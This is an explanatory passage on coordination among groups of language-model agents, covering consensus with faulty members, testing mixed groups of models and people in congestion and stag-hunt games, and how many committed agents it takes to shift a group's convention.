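Conventional computer programs can be designed to reach agreement as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of language models can fail to agree even when the faulty share is well below a third.

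### Testing in mixed groups

A model that does well with copies of itself may fail with other models, as Gemini did when a single Qwen agent skipped its last payment. Ballestero and colleagues also found that different models matched each other's choices less often than copies of the same model did. Fewer matches would help in congestion games but could hurt in a stag hunt with a high threshold. Groups that include people need separate tests, partly because the options that stand out to people differ from those that stand out to models.

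These tests should report results for each type of participant as well as for the group. Ezaki and colleagues had people and agents share the two roads, and people increasingly took the one that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. In a stag hunt, people could instead do worse than the agents if they choose Stag while too many agents choose Hare.

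A developer planning a joint migration might want to know how many committed agents it takes to move everyone else to a new convention. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that this number depends on the model, the size of the group and the two conventions involved. In small groups it can also vary substantially from run to run, so a single small pilot could be misleading.
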